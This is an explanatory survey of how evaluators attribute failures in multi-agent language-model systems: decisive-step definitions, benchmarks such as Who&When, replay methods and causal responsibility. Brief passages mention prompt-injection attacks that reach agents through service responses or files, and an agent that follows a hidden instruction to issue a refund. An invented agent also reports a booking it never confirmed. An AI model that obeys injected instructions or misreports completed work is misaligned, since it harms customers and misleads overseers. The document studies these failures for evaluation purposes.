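An evaluator who puts a clerk in the agent's place has to choose the step at which the clerk takes over. If the run failed after fifty steps, the evaluator first needs to know roughly where it went wrong. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. Most of their work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns. For example, one may plan while others browse the web or write code.

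### The definition in Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much later work has adopted, and published a data set of failed runs called Who&When. They write a run as a trajectory τ and its result as Z(τ), which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that action with a correct one, leave every earlier step unchanged, and adjust the later steps to fit. If τ′ is the new trajectory, the mistake is decisive when

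Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The *decisive step* in a failed run is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the run into a success.

In an invented example, a user asks what it would cost to send three people to a conference at the early rate.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the early ticket price |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the conference page, which lists early tickets at €240 and regular ones at €310 |
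| 3 | Researcher | Reports that an early ticket costs €310 |
| 4 | Calculator | Multiplies €310 by three and gets €930 |
| 5 | Planner | Tells the user that the cost is €930 |

Step 3 is decisive. If the researcher had reported €240, the calculator would have reached the correct total of €720. The wrong total first appears at step 4, but the calculator multiplied correctly. The planner might have corrected the total at step 5 by checking the page before answering, but step 3 came earlier.

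At step 1, the planner could also have prevented the failure by asking for a word-for-word quotation. Step 1 is still not decisive, because asking for the price was not a mistake. So someone has to decide which actions were mistakes before applying the definition, and the formula has no rule for this.

### Runs that recover from an early mistake

Suppose the researcher had first opened last year's page, noticed the date, and found the right page before misreading the price. Whether opening the wrong page was decisive depends on how the evaluator adjusts the later steps. Zhang and colleagues describe these steps as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means removing every later mistake too, correcting the first step leads to success, so a harmless slip counts as decisive. If the researcher instead behaves as before, the misreading still happens, so only the misreading is decisive.

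*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the "first unrecoverable failure". Its annotators marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from.

Barke and colleagues give an example from Who&When in which a coordinating agent sent a browsing agent to fetch documents. Who&When labels step 3 as the decisive error, where the browsing agent could not get them. But the coordinator later gave the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded a paper. At step 33 the file agent tried to open a file that did not exist, and the run never recovered, so Barke and colleagues label step 33 as the decisive error instead.

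"Unrecoverable" may be too strong a word for what a log can show. The log shows only that this agent did not recover, and a better agent might have looked in the download folder and found the paper. The step an evaluator marks as decisive can therefore depend on how capable the agent was later in the run.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also argues that Who&When tends to mark the first possible mistake, which capable agents may repair. The paper's diagnostic tool, AgentScope, looks for the failure whose later effects best explain the bad result.

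The choice of definition matters most in runs with many failures. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, but only 52 in 39 runs of τ-bench's retail tasks.

For a decision score, an evaluator should record every agent error instead of choosing one. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tests its evaluation software on TRAIL, a data set that takes this approach, with 841 labelled errors in 148 runs, some of which succeeded. Scored this way, the browsing agent could still lose marks for its failure at step 3 if the failure was avoidable, and the coordinator would get credit for working around it.

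### What the definition does with an outage

Under the Who&When definition, a failure is always attributed to an agent and a step, never to the booking service. Suppose the service in the booking run was down from 10:02:25 until the evening. The agent could have waited until then, or booked through a travel site that the customer had never mentioned. If the evaluator counts any action that would have succeeded as "correct", the request at 10:02:31 becomes the decisive mistake and the verdict leaves out the outage.

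Who&When annotators cannot label a run as having no decisive step. When no agent made an obvious mistake, the guidelines require them to "decide one single agent" anyway, and the model judges get the same instruction. This rules out an otherwise sensible defense of the definition, that sending the request was not a mistake and so the run has no decisive step.

The definition can also miss an obvious agent error. If the service was still down at 10:03:06, an honest message would not have produced a booking, so the false message was not decisive. If the service had come back a second earlier, replacing the message with another attempt would have saved the run, and the same message would be decisive. The agent knew the same things in both cases, but a grade based only on the decisive step would change with the state of the server.

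To avoid blaming the agent for an outage, the definition needs a limit on which corrected actions are reasonable. Let *R* be the set of reasonable actions at a given step. An action belongs in *R* only if the agent had the tools and permission to take it, and if a competent operator might have chosen it with the information available at the time. A step is then decisive if

- the agent's action was outside *R*, and
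- some action in *R* would have turned the failure into a success.

If no step meets both conditions, the evaluator records that the run has no decisive agent step and lists the environmental failure separately. In the booking run, checking for a reservation and retrying after the timeout belong in *R*. Waiting until the evening belongs there only if the customer could wait, and using an unknown travel site probably does not.

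Even with this limit, the false message still has to count as an agent error, whether or not it was decisive.

Some newer methods partly include such a limit. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tells a model judge to consider whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point, though the judge still has to name a step. Barke and colleagues let their judge answer "inconclusive" when it finds no critical failure that the evidence supports.

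### How accurately people and models find the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of these systems, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the runs, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs. When an agent had failed to find something online, the experts checked whether it was on the websites. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

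Zhang and colleagues then tested how often GPT-4o agreed with the labels. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step in 14.2 per cent when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Both figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the model being given the correct answer to the task. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the agent in about 21 per cent of cases and the step in about 12 per cent. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero whichever way the model read them.

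Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of long ones. The percentages imply there were only 28 long logs, so one log changes a score by almost 4 percentage points.

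The task is hard partly because the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. A judge that looks for the most suspicious step may choose one of those recovery attempts. The paper's method, SOAP, scores each step using a model's internal activations, then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on.

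The table compares step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| Five 2026 models, prompted directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| AgentScope | 25–78% | 22–34% |
| SOAP, with a small open model | 48% | 34% |

The tests did not all use the same runs, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, also traces how later steps use earlier ones. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked one film in it, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly chose step 16. With the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7 per cent of all Who&When runs, compared with 17.9 per cent when the same model read the whole log without DeFA. Removing the links between steps while keeping the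 same candidate steps lowered accuracy to 40.2 per cent. In logs of 33 steps or more, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2 per cent of the time.

Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor built by planting errors in runs. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of 300 text runs from Pro. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7 per cent on the same runs without DeFA, so most of the improvement over Who&When comes from the change in data. The Pro runs seem to be shorter, and some have more than one accepted answer. A planted error also has a known location, while the original labels depend on the annotators' judgement. It is unclear whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones.

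Locating an error is also easier than explaining it. On the same Pro runs, DeFA identified the type of error in only 41 per cent of cases.

Breaking up the log can help a judge even when the model stays the same. Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, gave GPT-5.4 long records of software tasks. When it read a whole record, 7 per cent of the steps it flagged matched a labelled error. When their software had it assess each step separately, 86 per cent did. This measure does not penalise a judge for errors it misses, so the software may look better than it is.

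An evaluator can use these tools to decide which steps to read first, but they are not accurate enough to settle who was at fault in a single run. They may be more useful for counting failures across many runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all three methods of reading the Magentic-One logs correctly showed that the browsing agent made the decisive error most often, even though they often chose the wrong step.

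### How AgentRx finds a step

AgentRx, the tool that Barke and colleagues built, gives its judge specific evidence as well as the log. It works in four stages:

1. It converts the log into a common format.
2. It writes constraints, which are rules that the run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' schemas, meaning the descriptions of what each tool accepts and returns, and from the company's policy if there is one. Others come from the task and from what has happened so far.
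3. It checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. A program checks simple rules, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation. Every violation goes into a log with the step number and the evidence.
4. A model judge reads the run, the violations and a checklist of questions about each type of failure. It chooses the first step whose violations are enough to explain why the run failed, and gives that step a category. It can disregard a violation if the context shows that it did not matter.

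For example, a shopping agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the available options in the tool's response and compared the count with the agent's claim. The numbers did not match, so the judge received the violation and the part of the log that contradicted the agent.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand. The runs came from τ-bench, Magentic-One, Flash (a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services) and two earlier collections of failed runs. They report that AgentRx improved step accuracy over earlier work by an average of 75 per cent in relative terms. On τ-bench, step accuracy was 42.7 per cent with AgentRx, compared with 18.8 per cent with an adapted Who&When method.

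Part of that gain comes from using a better prompt, as a comparison with the same GPT-5 judge working without AgentRx's evidence shows.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The last column shows the best of several configurations for each source, which probably overstates AgentRx's performance slightly. The Flash runs are easy to search because half of them have three steps or fewer.

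Violations can also mislead the judge about the cause of a failure. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a fault at the service's address, so the correct category was a system failure. But most of the recorded violations concerned how the agent had written the query and chosen the server cluster, which suggested an agent error.

### Failures that are not plainly agent errors

AgentRx sorts failures into nine categories. Five describe what the agent did wrong:

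- departing from instructions or a plan
- inventing information
- calling a tool with invalid inputs
- misreading a tool's output
- misunderstanding the user's goal

The other four are not plainly agent errors. The table gives their shares of the failed runs. Barke and colleagues do not group the categories this way, so the totals are sums of their published figures.

| Category | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections |
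|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request that no tool supports | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Guardrail or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| System failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Total | about 41% | about 33% | about 30% | about 4% |

These totals come to 45 of the 170 runs, or 26 per cent, so an evaluator who assumed that every failed run contained a decisive agent error could be wrong about a quarter of them.

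The true share of runs without an agent error could be much lower. AgentRx's checklist for an underspecified request includes whether the agent went ahead without the missing information or did not ask for it when needed. By the four-question test, an agent that could have asked made an error. Without this category, the totals fall to about 8 per cent for τ-bench and 14 per cent for Flash. An agent that met a system failure may also have been able to retry, but each run gets only one category.

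Barke and colleagues break down the judge's τ-bench results by category for two configurations. In both, the judge never correctly identified an underspecified request, the most common type of failure. An evaluator who relied on the judge's categories to separate agent errors from other failures would therefore have misclassified a third of the τ-bench runs.

### What the full execution record adds

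A transcript of what each agent wrote can leave out what each agent received, such as the timeout error in the booking run.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a data set, TraceElephant, that preserves this information. It covers 380 runs of three agent systems, and 220 of those runs failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), TraceElephant records the input, the model's output and the tool interactions for every action. It also stores the task, the agents' configuration and the structure of the system.

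Zheng and colleagues cite TraceElephant as evidence that access to the full record can substantially improve attribution. This makes sense because many mistakes are visible only when an investigator can compare an agent's output with its input. In the conference example, an investigator could not identify the misreading at step 3 without the page the researcher opened at step 2.

Even with a complete record, a grader can miss the decisive step in most runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP with the small model Qwen3.5-9B on two parts of TraceElephant, and it found the decisive step in 35.7 per cent of runs in one part and 23.2 per cent in the other. A fuller record is also longer, and models already struggle with long logs.

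### What agreement between annotators shows

Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs, and Barke and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.89 across the three pairs of annotators, where 1 is perfect. This check did not cover the other 140 runs, which include all those from earlier collections.

High agreement between annotators shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently. Without it, an evaluator could not tell whether a model had made a mistake or had sided with a different annotator. But annotators can agree and still be wrong about the cause, because they read the same log under the same instructions. If the log recorded a timeout but the agent received an empty reply marked "ok", every annotator might blame the agent for ignoring the timeout.

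Annotators can also agree because of their instructions. If they have to name an agent even when none made an obvious mistake, they may all choose the last one to act before an outage. They also know that every run in the set failed, which encourages hindsight bias. In the run with the missing file, the Who&When annotators settled on step 3 and Barke and colleagues on step 33. Agreement within each team could not have revealed this difference, because it arose from the teams' different definitions.

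Consensus after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent labels, since a confident annotator may persuade the others. Zhang and colleagues required all annotators to agree in the end, so the final labels don't show which cases were doubtful. A model that disagrees with one of these labels may occasionally be right but still be marked wrong.

Evaluators can make the labels more informative by keeping each annotator's first answer and allowing "no agent error" as a verdict. To test whether the chosen step caused the failure, they would have to rerun the trajectory with that step corrected.

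## Testing a cause by replaying the run

A finished log shows the events that came before a failure, but not what would have happened if one of them had been different. Suppose a booking agent opens the airline's help page in 80 per cent of its failed runs and 10 per cent of its successful ones. The page may be confusing the agent, or the agent may open it only when it is already stuck. To find out which, an evaluator has to run some of the failed cases again without the help page.

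Counts from finished runs can also reflect how the designers built the test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a set of safety tests in which attacks reach an agent through services' responses or local files. Service responses carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but this is not evidence that agents trust services too much, because service responses also carried the attack in 84.6 per cent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label. After they adjusted for the type of attack and of harmful behaviour, they found no clear difference between the two routes.

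Annotators who label the decisive step face the same difficulty, because they too read a finished log. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In seven of those 14, it found no clear error at the labelled step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step matched 67 to 96 per cent of the labels on existing data sets. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

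### How a replay works

*Counterfactual replay* means rerunning a recorded run from a chosen point with one thing changed, to test whether that thing caused the outcome. It has five steps:

1. Restore the state just before the chosen step, including everything the agent had read by then.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action or a tool's response.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own until the run ends.
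4. Repeat this several times, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. Run the same number of replays with nothing changed, and compare the success rates.

If the agent succeeds in four of five replays with a corrected action and in one of five with the original action, the correction raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. Canale and Soulis call the unchanged replays a "placebo".

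The placebo matters because some failed runs succeed on a second try. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed runs of MathChat, a multi-agent system, on problems from the GSMPlus mathematics set. With nothing changed, 42.1 per cent of the runs succeeded, and repairing a suspected step did not clearly raise that rate. Repairs clearly helped in four other set-ups. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which tested three multi-agent systems, rerunning the whole task without guidance repaired 3.8 to 8.8 per cent of the failures, while changing a suspicious step repaired 16.4 to 25.0 per cent.

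Without a placebo, an evaluator who tries enough repairs will eventually find a "cause" by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step full responsibility if any of several proposed replacements leads to success. If an agent recovers by chance in 10 per cent of its continuations, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 41 per cent of the time. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which would cut the chance of a false result to about 5 per cent.

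Changing only one thing can also be hard. Suppose an agent deleted a folder by mistake, and the evaluator removes the deletion from the transcript but leaves the folder missing. The agent then continues in a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the evaluator has to start the replay before the deletion or restore the folder as well.

### Repairing the agent and the environment separately

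Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) warn in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a genuine defect, the model's random sampling, a condition in the environment or an interaction among these. Repeated replays account for the sampling. To separate the agent's part from the environment's, an evaluator can replay the run with the original action and with a corrected one, each in both the original environment and a repaired one.

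Repairing the environment might mean replacing a faulty tool response with the right one and letting the agent react. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, which corrupts a document the agent has retrieved and reruns the later steps. Those steps are therefore the agent's real response to the corruption, not edits to the transcript.

The table applies the design to four invented versions of the booking run. A pass means the customer ends up with the right flight. The corrected action is either to request the right date or to look for the reservation and try again before reporting a booking.

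| Version of the run | Nothing changed | Service repaired | Action corrected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service down until evening; agent reports a booking without checking | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Service slow but working; agent requests the wrong date | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Service down for a few seconds; agent reports a booking without checking | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
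| Service down until evening; agent requests the wrong date | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If only repairing the service makes the replay succeed, the outage caused the missing booking. The agent's false message was still an error, but it was not why the customer had no flight. If only correcting the agent's action makes the replay succeed, the wrong date caused the failure, and the slow service happened alongside it without causing it.

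If either repair alone makes the run succeed, the failure needed both faults. For example, a run might fail because a service went down for a few seconds and the agent didn't check. It would have succeeded if the service had stayed up or the agent had checked. If the run succeeds only after both repairs, each fault was enough to cause the failure on its own. If it still fails after both repairs, the evaluator has missed something, such as a mistake in the answer key.

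The replay has to start before the earlier of the two faults. The evaluator should also write the corrected action as a rule, such as "check that the reservation exists before reporting it", because a scripted reply to the timeout would make no sense in replays where the service works.

Repairing the environment can make a run succeed even when the agent caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same program one after another. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when each one started from correctly repaired code, and 36.5 per cent when they inherited the code as earlier work had left it. If the agent did that earlier work, resetting the code repairs the agent's own mistakes.

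### When there is more than one cause

Under the *but-for* test, used in law, an event caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. The test gives a sensible answer when fixing either of two events alone would have prevented the failure. The customer would have had a flight without the brief outage, and also without the unchecked report, so both are but-for causes.

The two effects cannot be added, because each repair alone raises the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the sum would be 200 points when the total gain is only 100. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that testing one step at a time double-counts in this way whenever a failure needs two faults.

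The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would be enough to produce the failure. Suppose the service is down until the evening and the agent also requests the wrong date. Fixing either fault alone would still leave the customer without a correct booking, so by the test neither fault caused the failure.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a solution in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). In simplified form, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

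- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some way to set other facts so that the outcome depends on the event, and with those facts set, the outcome still occurs if the event stays as it was.
- No smaller part of the event would meet the first two conditions.

To apply this to the wrong date, imagine that the service had worked. The run would still have failed with the wrong date, but would have succeeded with the right one, so the wrong date was an actual cause. Imagining the right date shows in the same way that the outage was one too. The replays supply both comparisons, since the evaluator only has to compare each single repair with the combination of both. (Halpern later revised the definition so that in cases like this the two faults together are the cause, and each is a part of it.)

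Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a number in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The *degree of responsibility* of a cause is

1 / (1 + k)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In their best-known example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five votes would have to switch before any single voter could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

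In the booking runs where either repair alone is enough, the outage and the agent's unchecked report each have a responsibility of 1. Where both repairs are needed, each fault has a responsibility of 1/2, because repairing it makes a difference only once the other fault is repaired. These numbers need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total.

### Dividing the gain between two repairs

An evaluator who does want shares can use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains from working together. Each member's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible joining order. Here the members are the two repairs.

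Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 per cent of replays with no repair, 60 per cent with the environment repaired, 50 per cent with the action corrected and 90 per cent with both. The two repairs together raise the success rate by 80 percentage points.

| Order of repairs | Gain from repairing the environment | Gain from correcting the action |
|---|---|---|
| Environment first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
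| Action first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The environment's share of the gain is therefore 0.45 and the agent's is 0.35. The shares add up to 0.8, while the gains from each repair alone add up to 0.9, because some runs would succeed with either repair. Neither share includes the 10 per cent of replays that fail even with both repairs.

A share describes how much these two repairs raise the success rate of this agent from this point in this run. It doesn't measure blame, because the calculation ignores what the agent knew. The agent that ordered 600 parts at a stale price would get a share even if it had no way to check the price, because a different order would improve the result. The false booking message during the all-day outage was an error, but its share is zero because correcting it would not raise the success rate.

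Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which in their theory depends on what a person believed before acting. They describe a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Shares also don't show whether one repair would be enough. Two faults each get half of the gain whether either repair works alone or both are needed. A developer would make one repair in the first case and both in the second, so the evaluator should publish the four success rates as well as the shares.

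### Experiments that intervene in failed runs

Most published methods change only the agent's side of the run. In DoVer, a language model divides a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and proposes what went wrong in each. It then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or its instruction to another agent, and the system resumes from that point. Ma and colleagues replayed the run three times with each edit.

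After an edit, 17.6 per cent of runs succeeded on each of two task sets from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on an easier set of general-assistant tasks, and 49.0 per cent on GSMPlus with MathChat. These rates include any runs that would have succeeded if replayed unchanged. *MASIF* found a 42.1 per cent success rate without any repair, also on GSMPlus with MathChat, so chance may explain much of the 49.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because the underlying models were probably different.

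DoVer treats failed repairs more carefully, because an edited run may fail either because the proposed cause is wrong or because the agents did not follow the edit. Ma and colleagues treated a cause as refuted only if the agents had carried out the edit in at least two of the three runs and made little progress. In one such case, the model had attributed the failure to a browsing agent not finding a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the run failed again. The tests were inconclusive for between 29 and 67 per cent of the proposed causes in the three sets of general tasks.

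One inconclusive run shows why it helps to repair the environment too. The edit was an instruction to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files. Edits of the same kind then repaired this run and two others. They do not report whether the better tools would have been enough without the edits.

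*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to improve the diagnosis. A model picks a suspected step, and the replay tests it with a repair written for that diagnosis. If the repaired run succeeds, the model compares it with the failed run to help make its final choice of the faulty step. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model, with the largest gains on structured tool-use tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Lin and colleagues also tried placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step, but ran these at temperature 0.2 and the main replays at 0, so the controls were not exact matches.

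REFLECT inserts its repair as a message to the agent, and a helpful message might rescue a run even if the diagnosis is wrong. Canale and Soulis rule this out by letting the diagnosing model replace only one action and deleting any free text in it. They tested 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online retailer's back office, replaying each correction five times and the original action five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than replaying the original action did, but no difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that nearly always recurred, so their results may not apply to runs that failed partly by chance.

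Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, has a basic test that lets the same agent choose again at a given step, so it doesn't need a corrected action. If the results improve, the original choice mattered. The method can also force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the history or swap the model. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The agent had already made the decision before it issued the refund, which is the step a log reader might blame.

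Choosing again at one step also gives the agent a new chance at every later step. Redrawing an irrelevant early step can therefore seem to fix the run when the improvement came from a different decision later. To address this, Shah picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. This method can miss an error that the agent makes every time, because the agent would repeat it when choosing again.

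Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In one, the method found the decisive step. In another, where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, it estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. The estimates added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. These results are good evidence that the calculation works, but not that it finds the causes of real failures.

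### Checking that the restored run matches the original

A replay can explain the original failure only if the restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce argue that anyone who attributes a failure to an earlier event should measure how closely the two match. To do so, the evaluator restores the run without changing anything and reports how often the continuation agrees with a separately executed original. They found no such measurement in DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay or the other replay methods they examined.

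Their own experiment shows why a snapshot may not be enough to reproduce a run. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated test whose tools can fail at random, and saved 24 states partway through its tasks. A fixed script acted as the agent, so no language model could add randomness. Checksums confirmed that the restored snapshots were identical to the saved ones, but the continued run still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

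The snapshots had not recorded how far the run had got through its sequence of random numbers, which is usually fixed by the seed. The restored run therefore used different numbers, and different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by repeating every recorded step from the start also worked.

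In all 24 cases, the five restored copies of a state agreed with each other because they all resumed from the same wrong position. Comparing the copies would therefore not have revealed the problem.

A mismatch like this could lead an evaluator to the wrong cause. Suppose a tool failed in the original run but works in the replay with the corrected action. The evaluator may credit the correction with a success that came from the working tool. In the experiment, the script repeated each failed call until it worked, so the final grade never changed and the differences between runs didn't show up in the grades. It is unknown how such differences would affect an agent run by a language model.

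Restoring can also fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying saved database files back into AppWorld had no effect until they cleared older copies from the program's memory, and the software raised no error. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by repeating all the recorded actions before each replay and checking that every response matches the original byte for byte. An exact match is possible because their simulated retailer has no random events.

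How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the claim. An evaluator who compares one replay with the original run needs the two to be identical up to the point of the change. An evaluator who compares success rates over many replays only needs unchanged replays to succeed about as often as the live agent would from the same point. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats choosing which restored states are fit for analysis as a separate problem from finding the cause.

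### Limits of replay

Detecting a small effect takes many replays. In the Shapley example, the difference between the environment's share and the agent's is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. With 20 replays of each combination, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 0.31, so the evaluator could not tell which share was larger. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 190 replays of each combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added suspected cause, from four for two causes to 1,024 for ten. Shah's method reduces the work by sampling some of the possible orders instead of trying every combination.

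Some failures don't recur reliably enough to study. *Before the Fall* looked for the shortest opening part of a run after which the agent would keep failing. It found one in 13 of 25 natural failures. In another five, the agent failed even from the beginning, and the other seven gave unstable results.

Models hosted by an outside company add randomness that the evaluator cannot control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model repeated requests with identical text and the same seed, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. On servers they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The sample is small, but an evaluator who uses a hosted model should probably plan to compare success rates instead of exact runs.

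Events in the real world often can't be rerun. An evaluator can restart a simulated customer, but a real customer who has received a false confirmation will remember it, and a live website may have changed since the failure. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones. Even a simulated run may be impossible to restart if the harness did not save its state. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, which contained only the agents' messages, so they ran the tasks again to collect new failures.

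A replay's result also depends on which repair the evaluator chooses. In the Shapley example, suppose a better repair to the environment raises success to 80 per cent on its own, while the other three rates stay the same. The environment's share rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the agent's falls from 0.35 to 0.25, even though the agent's original action has not changed. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run, so a successful repair does not prove that the evaluator has found the only cause or the earliest one.

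A repair can also require more than the agent could reasonably have done. *AgenTracer* (2025) replaced agents' actions with guidance from an "oracle", a source of correct actions, to help label more than 2,000 failed runs. If a run succeeds only because the oracle had information the agent could not have had, the replay does not show that the agent made an error. To judge the agent, the evaluator should therefore use only reasonable corrections, as for the decisive step, and choose them before seeing which ones work.

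## Reviewing an incident after the event

Investigators usually cannot replay a real accident, so they study a single event using whatever records the machines kept. They also know from the start that it ended badly, which makes hindsight bias more likely. The company that built or ran the agent often holds the logs and decides who may read them.

The purpose is different too. A grader wants a score for the agent, while most investigators want to prevent the next accident.

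### Four procedures and what they do with operator error

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame or liability are kept separate. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. The annex also limits the use of cockpit recordings outside the investigation, because people may stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used in court. Investigators can still report that a pilot misread an instrument, but they do not decide whether the pilot should be punished.

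The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for military aviation, places operator error within a structure of four levels, and the reviewer looks for problems at each. The last column of the table applies these levels to the booking run, with invented findings for the upper levels.

| Level | What it covers | Possible finding |
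|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | What the operator did wrong | The agent reported a booking without checking |
| Preconditions | The operator's state and working conditions | No instruction explained what to do after a timeout |
| Unsafe supervision | Planning, training and oversight | Nobody had tested the agent with a failing service |
| Organisational influences | Resources, priorities and procedures | The company valued quick replies above correct ones |

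HFACS divides unsafe acts into errors, which are mistakes of skill, judgement or perception, and violations, which are deliberate breaches of the rules. The same harmful action can be either, depending on what the operator knew.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, designed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to go beyond classification. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) treats an accident as a failure of control. The reviewer lists everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from the operator to the regulator, and asks what each was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. A CAST reviewer would not stop at "operator error" with the booking agent, but would ask what led it to treat a request without a reply as a completed booking.

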